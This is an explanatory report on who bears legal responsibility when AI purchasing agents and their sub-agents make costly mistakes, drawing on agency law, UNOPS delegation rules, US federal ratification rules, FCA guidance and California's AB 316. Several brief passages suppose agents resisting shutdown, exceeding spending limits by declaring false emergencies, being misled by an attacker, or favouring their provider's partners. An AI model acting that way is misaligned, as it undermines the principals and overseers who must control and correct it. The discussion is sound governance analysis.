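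Vague credentials could weaken the firm's position. A token that permits "orders.create" without stating an amount shows the supplier no limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. The supplier might still rely on the technical authorisation as the firm's own manifestation that the agent had authority.

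Some limits are also hard for a supplier to apply. If the credential shows a $20,000 monthly limit, the carton supplier can't tell how much the other sub-agents have spent elsewhere. A $4,000 order might bring the total to $23,000 but look normal to the supplier. The firm could let suppliers query the remaining budget, but that would reveal its spending. Otherwise, it should rely on its own ledger to prevent overspending and expect to bear any resulting loss.

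The safest course is to put the checks in the supply contract. The manufacturer and the supplier could agree that an order from an AI agent is valid only with a current credential covering the full amount, and that the supplier must check with the manufacturer's server that the credential is still valid before accepting any order above $1,000. They could also agree who bears the loss if the server is down, or if an order arrives in the few minutes before a revocation takes effect. A one-off buyer on a public website is unlikely to negotiate such terms, so the outcome in that case would still depend on what the seller could reasonably believe.

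## Who answers for a sub-agent's acts

Suppose the packaging sub-agent spends $3,800 on ordinary cartons when the export customer needed food-safe ones. The order was within the sub-agent's limits, so the manufacturer has to pay the supplier, but it must still decide who answers for the loss. If a human buyer had made this mistake, the firm would hold the buyer and the manager who assigned the task responsible. A program can't repay the money or be deterred by the threat of dismissal, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies behind it.

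### Accountability stays with the delegator

In most organisations, managers who delegate authority stay accountable for how others use it. At UNOPS, delegators are accountable for the outcomes of the authority they delegate and must oversee its use. Recipients are accountable to the delegator, and both are responsible for their own decisions. Each delegation therefore adds someone who must answer for the result without releasing anyone higher up. If a manager delegates to a supervisor and the supervisor delegates to a buyer, all three may have to explain a bad order.

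Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as transferring accountability along with authority. If accountability moved down the chain, a manager could avoid blame for a risky decision by giving it to a junior. A manager who remains accountable has a reason to choose someone capable, explain the task properly and check the work.

To enforce this rule, UNOPS requires delegates to take initial and refresher courses, and they may lose their authority if they fall behind. Delegators regularly review delegates' performance. If a delegate misuses authority, acts outside its limits or is negligent, UNOPS may review the decisions, discipline the delegate, or both. Delegates can't defend a decision by claiming they didn't know the rules.

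A firm can also dismiss an employee, and the law can hold the employee personally liable. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, summarises the American rules. Agents are liable to their principal for harm caused by breaching duties such as loyalty and care. They are also liable to outsiders for their own fraud or negligence, even when they act within their authority. Few buyers could repay a large loss, so the risk of dismissal probably influences them more than the risk of a lawsuit.

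Some of these measures have counterparts for AI agents. The manufacturer can test a sub-agent before using it and shut it down if it performs badly. But shutting down the packaging sub-agent doesn't make the other three more careful, as firing an employee might do for coworkers. The manufacturer would have to correct the other sub-agents' instructions or controls.

### Legal subagents and co-agents

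In agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes this rule from section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement. Suppose the manufacturer hires a procurement company to buy its packaging, and the company gives the work to a freelance buyer with the manufacturer's consent. If the freelancer carelessly buys the wrong cartons, the procurement company is responsible to the manufacturer, even if it chose the freelancer carefully. The freelancer owes duties to both companies.

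The result changes if the manufacturer hires the freelancer itself. The freelancer and the procurement company are then co-agents, meaning they both act for the same principal. The procurement company answers for its own mistakes, such as passing on the wrong specification, but not for the freelancer's.

Employees of one firm are usually co-agents. A manager who hires a buyer does so on the firm's behalf, so the buyer becomes the firm's agent, not the manager's subagent. If the buyer orders the wrong cartons, the firm may discipline the manager for poor supervision, but the manager normally doesn't have to repay the firm for the buyer's mistake. The manager's accountability is therefore mostly a matter of employment. By contrast, a company that acts as another company's agent and appoints a legal subagent may have to compensate that company for the subagent's mistakes.

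The roles aren't always clear. Kolt quotes the Restatement's warning that someone in a transaction might be an agent, a subagent, an agent for several principals, or a service provider who isn't anyone's agent. The same person may also change roles during a series of dealings.

### Who runs the sub-agent

The packaging sub-agent isn't a legal subagent, because it isn't a person. Cheong and co-authors argue that an AI agent also fails two requirements agency law sets for subagents. It can't be personally liable to the principal, because it has no assets to lose. It can't consistently put the principal's interests above those of the company that appointed it, because the developer's instructions override the user's. They conclude that the company providing the AI service must be the agent and take full responsibility for what its AI does.

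To apply section 3.15, the manufacturer should therefore look at the company that runs each program and at who appointed that company:

| Who runs the packaging sub-agent | Legal relationship | Who answers to the manufacturer for the sub-agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, which also runs the purchasing agent | None between the two programs | No other company; the manufacturer's own staff answer internally |
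| A sourcing company, appointed by a procurement company that runs the purchasing agent | The sourcing company is a legal subagent | The procurement company, and the sourcing company for breach of its own duties |
| A sourcing company, appointed by the manufacturer to work alongside the procurement company | The two companies are co-agents | The sourcing company |
| The manufacturer, using software from a vendor | The vendor is usually not an agent | The manufacturer's own staff, unless a contract or product liability law gives it a claim against the vendor |

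The logs could look the same in all four cases, with the purchasing agent passing a task to the packaging sub-agent. A token that proves the chain of delegation therefore doesn't show who has to pay for a mistake. The manufacturer's register of delegations should also record which company runs each agent and under which contract.

In the first case, the loss stays with the manufacturer. Suppose the purchasing agent left "food-safe" out of the request it passed on. In a human chain, the supervisor who shortened the message would bear much of the blame. With AI agents, the firm has to ask whether the operations manager set up adequate checks and whether the engineer who designed the hand-over should have attached the original request. If nobody was responsible for the hand-over, the firm might find that everyone had done their job even though the cartons were wrong.

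In the second case, the manufacturer can claim against the procurement company regardless of which of the two programs made the mistake. The procurement company answers for its own shortened message and for a careless choice by the sourcing company. In the third case, the manufacturer has to establish which company's program was at fault, and each company may blame the other. Lawyers call this the "many hands" problem. A practical solution is to appoint one company to answer for the whole chain.

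The amount the manufacturer recovers may also depend on the arrangement. Suppose the sub-agent itself was at fault, the cartons are worthless, and the sourcing company's contracts cap its liability at $500. If the manufacturer hired the sourcing company directly, it recovers $500 and loses $3,300. If the sourcing company is a legal subagent, the manufacturer can claim the full $3,800 from the procurement company, which then bears the $3,300, though the procurement company's own contract may also cap its liability. Cheong and co-authors note that American courts generally let contracts narrow an agent's duties if the principal consents, and that users of large platforms often consent without real bargaining power.

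In a chain of companies, a sub-agent also needs to know whom to tell when something looks wrong. Kolt asks whether it should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. Since a legal subagent owes duties to the principal too, the sourcing company should give its sub-agent a way to reach a person at the manufacturer. If the sub-agent reported only to the purchasing agent, its doubts might never reach anyone who knew the cartons were for food.

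### Adopting an unauthorised act afterwards

If an agent exceeds its authority but the principal wants the result anyway, the principal can ratify the act under the Restatement, which gives it the same effect as if the agent had been authorised all along. The principal must generally know the important facts and can't accept only the favourable parts of a transaction. A firm can also ratify through its conduct. If the manufacturer learns that the sub-agent had no authority to order $18,000 of cartons but uses them anyway, it has probably ratified the order.

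Ratification doesn't necessarily excuse the agent. Under the Restatement, a principal that ratifies only to avoid a loss still has a claim against the agent. A manufacturer could therefore keep an unauthorised order because cancelling would cost more, and still seek compensation from the sourcing company whose program placed it.

US federal agencies have a formal procedure for this in section 1.602-3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. In the text in force when the government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, an "unauthorized commitment" was an agreement that failed to bind the government solely because its representative lacked authority. A senior contracting official could ratify one if:

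- the government had accepted the goods or services, or otherwise benefited or would benefit
- the ratifying official had the authority to make such a contract
- the contract would have been proper if an authorised officer had made it
- a contracting officer found the price fair and reasonable and recommended payment, usually with a lawyer's agreement
- money was available both when the representative made the commitment and at the time of ratification
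- the ratification met any further limits set by the agency

Suppose a federal agency's AI agent has a $5,000 limit and orders $18,000 worth of cartons. The agency could ratify the order if it had received useful cartons at a normal price and had the money to pay for them. If the agent had also exhausted the agency's budget, the agency might be unable to ratify the order for lack of funds. Ratification also assumes that a "representative" made the commitment, a term that fits an employee better than a program, so the agency would probably have to treat the order as the act of whoever deployed the agent.

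Under the regulation, agencies should prevent such commitments and should not use ratification in a way that encourages them. This advice is more important for AI agents, because an agent could place hundreds of unauthorised orders before anyone reviewed the first. A firm that routinely ratified such orders would in effect raise the agent's signing limit without changing its authority matrix.

UNOPS uses ratification differently, giving staff permission in advance to exceed their authority in an emergency. They may do so if they need to act immediately to protect the organisation's operations, people, assets or reputation and can't reasonably get approval in time. They must report the decision in writing, as soon as possible, to the person who holds the authority, who can confirm it, revise it or take corrective measures. They must also document why they used the exception and immediately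 inform the director of risk and compliance.

A similar rule could help when the factory's gearbox fails at night and nobody answers the spare-parts sub-agent's request to buy a $7,200 replacement. But the sub-agent would have to decide for itself that the situation was an emergency. An attacker could mislead it with a false report of a breakdown, or it might treat an ordinary delay as an emergency because it was trying to finish its task. A person who invokes the UNOPS exception can expect questions the next morning, and so has a reason to use it sparingly.

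It would be safer for a person to declare the emergency. The night supervisor could report that the production line had stopped, and the ordering system could raise the limit for replacement parts to $8,000 until morning. The firm would have granted this authority in advance, so it wouldn't need to ratify the order, though it could still review it the next day.

Approving an action afterwards can also shift blame to the wrong person. Cheong and co-authors warn that AI providers could make users approve an agent's actions after they happen and then present a harmful result as the user's own decision. Suppose the sourcing company asks the operations manager to click "confirm" on a list of 40 orders every evening. The manager may not notice that one is for the wrong cartons. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, so the click shouldn't count as ratifying that order,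 but the manufacturer would still be wise to refuse a contract term that treats it that way.

Some businesses accept the consequences of their software's mistakes without a dispute. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose chief executive used AI tools to set up a sales site, write advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

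### Three views of agency law

Legal scholars disagree about how far agency law can help govern AI agents. Desai and Riedl use it mainly as a guide to design, Kolt uses it to identify problems but doubts that its usual remedies will work, and Cheong and co-authors think the comparison itself can mislead. All recognise that an AI agent doesn't respond to penalties as a person does.

Desai and Riedl say the controls built into programming interfaces are arguably stronger than the law's means of disciplining a human agent. They find that computer science has no good counterpart to an agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties when they train models. Better explanations of what an agent is doing could help users prevent or correct its mistakes.

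Kolt examines three ways in which principals control human agents:

- Incentives: a share of the profits motivates a person, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money. A developer could train it to value its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which incentives wouldn't fix.
- Monitoring: AI agents may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to follow. Other AI agents could monitor them but would be open to the same kinds of failure.
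- Enforcement: fines and prison mean nothing to a program, and shutting down an agent may be costly if a business depends on it. An agent trained to value its own freedom might resist being shut down.

Kolt therefore proposes new technical and legal infrastructure, including identifiers for agents, records of their activity, and liability for the people and companies responsible for unsafe agents. Liability would compensate victims and give developers and users a reason to be careful. Lawmakers would still have to decide who is liable, when, and under what standard of care.

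Cheong and co-authors make the more basic objection that an AI agent's loyalty is always divided. A human agent is supposed to be loyal to one principal unless all the principals agree otherwise, but an AI agent follows rules from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user. In their example, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. The agents might favour LitAI's partner publishers even when another publisher offers the author a better deal.

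Cheong and co-authors also reject a proposed limit on providers' liability. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment, and some scholars have suggested applying this rule to AI so that providers wouldn't be liable for unforeseeable acts. But courts decide what falls within that scope by asking, for example, whether an employee was drunk or pursuing a personal aim. An AI agent has no life outside its work, so Cheong and co-authors would treat all its deviations as within the scope and hold the provider fully responsible.

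Holding providers fully responsible may not make agents safer, however. Cheong and co-authors expect some providers to respond by discarding logs or splitting their systems across companies and countries to make liability harder to prove. Even a provider that tries to prevent harm may not know how, because researchers don't yet understand much of the models' behavior.

In the case of the carton mistake, an interface could easily refuse an $18,000 order, but it would accept $3,800 worth of ordinary cartons unless someone had entered the food-safe requirement as a limit. If a sourcing company ran the sub-agent, liability could give the company a reason to ask for such requirements, and a conflict of interest might matter if it earned commission from certain carton makers. If the manufacturer ran both agents, it would have no provider to blame for the hand-over, and the best available pressure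 would be on the manager who put the agents to work, as it has long been in corporations.

### What regulators and legislatures have settled

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has adopted a rule much like retained accountability. On November 24, 2026, it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), responsibility for compliance stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm builds an AI system or gets it from another company. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls can manage those risks as they arise.

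Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA ahead of trials of such agents with retail customers. An agent might move idle cash into an account that pays more interest. If it used a sub-agent from another company and the sub-agent broke a rule, the bank would still answer to the FCA. The distinction between sub-agents and co-agents would affect only whether the bank could recover its losses from the other company.

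Under the UK's regime for senior managers, the FCA can also take action against a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. This threat can deter the manager who approved the program, even though it can't deter the program itself. The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and relies on existing frameworks like this one.

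Albu reports that technology companies may need authorisation if their agents provide services such as payments, credit broking or financial advice. They can't avoid regulation just by calling themselves technology companies. A company that supplies a sub-agent to a bank could therefore itself have to answer to the FCA, depending on what the sub-agent does.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI caused it autonomously. Suppose food in the ordinary cartons becomes contaminated and the export customer sues the manufacturer in California. The manufacturer couldn't escape liability by arguing that its sub-agent had chosen the cartons on its own.

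AB 316 doesn't make the manufacturer automatically liable. The manufacturer could still argue that the cartons didn't cause the contamination, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was partly at fault. The same law would prevent a sourcing company from blaming its AI's autonomy, but it doesn't specify how the companies should divide the loss.

The FCA has left a similar gap. According to Albu, it asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what liabilities they might take on if they do. Until lawmakers or courts decide who bears the losses from agents' mistakes, companies that share a chain of agents will have to divide those losses by contract.
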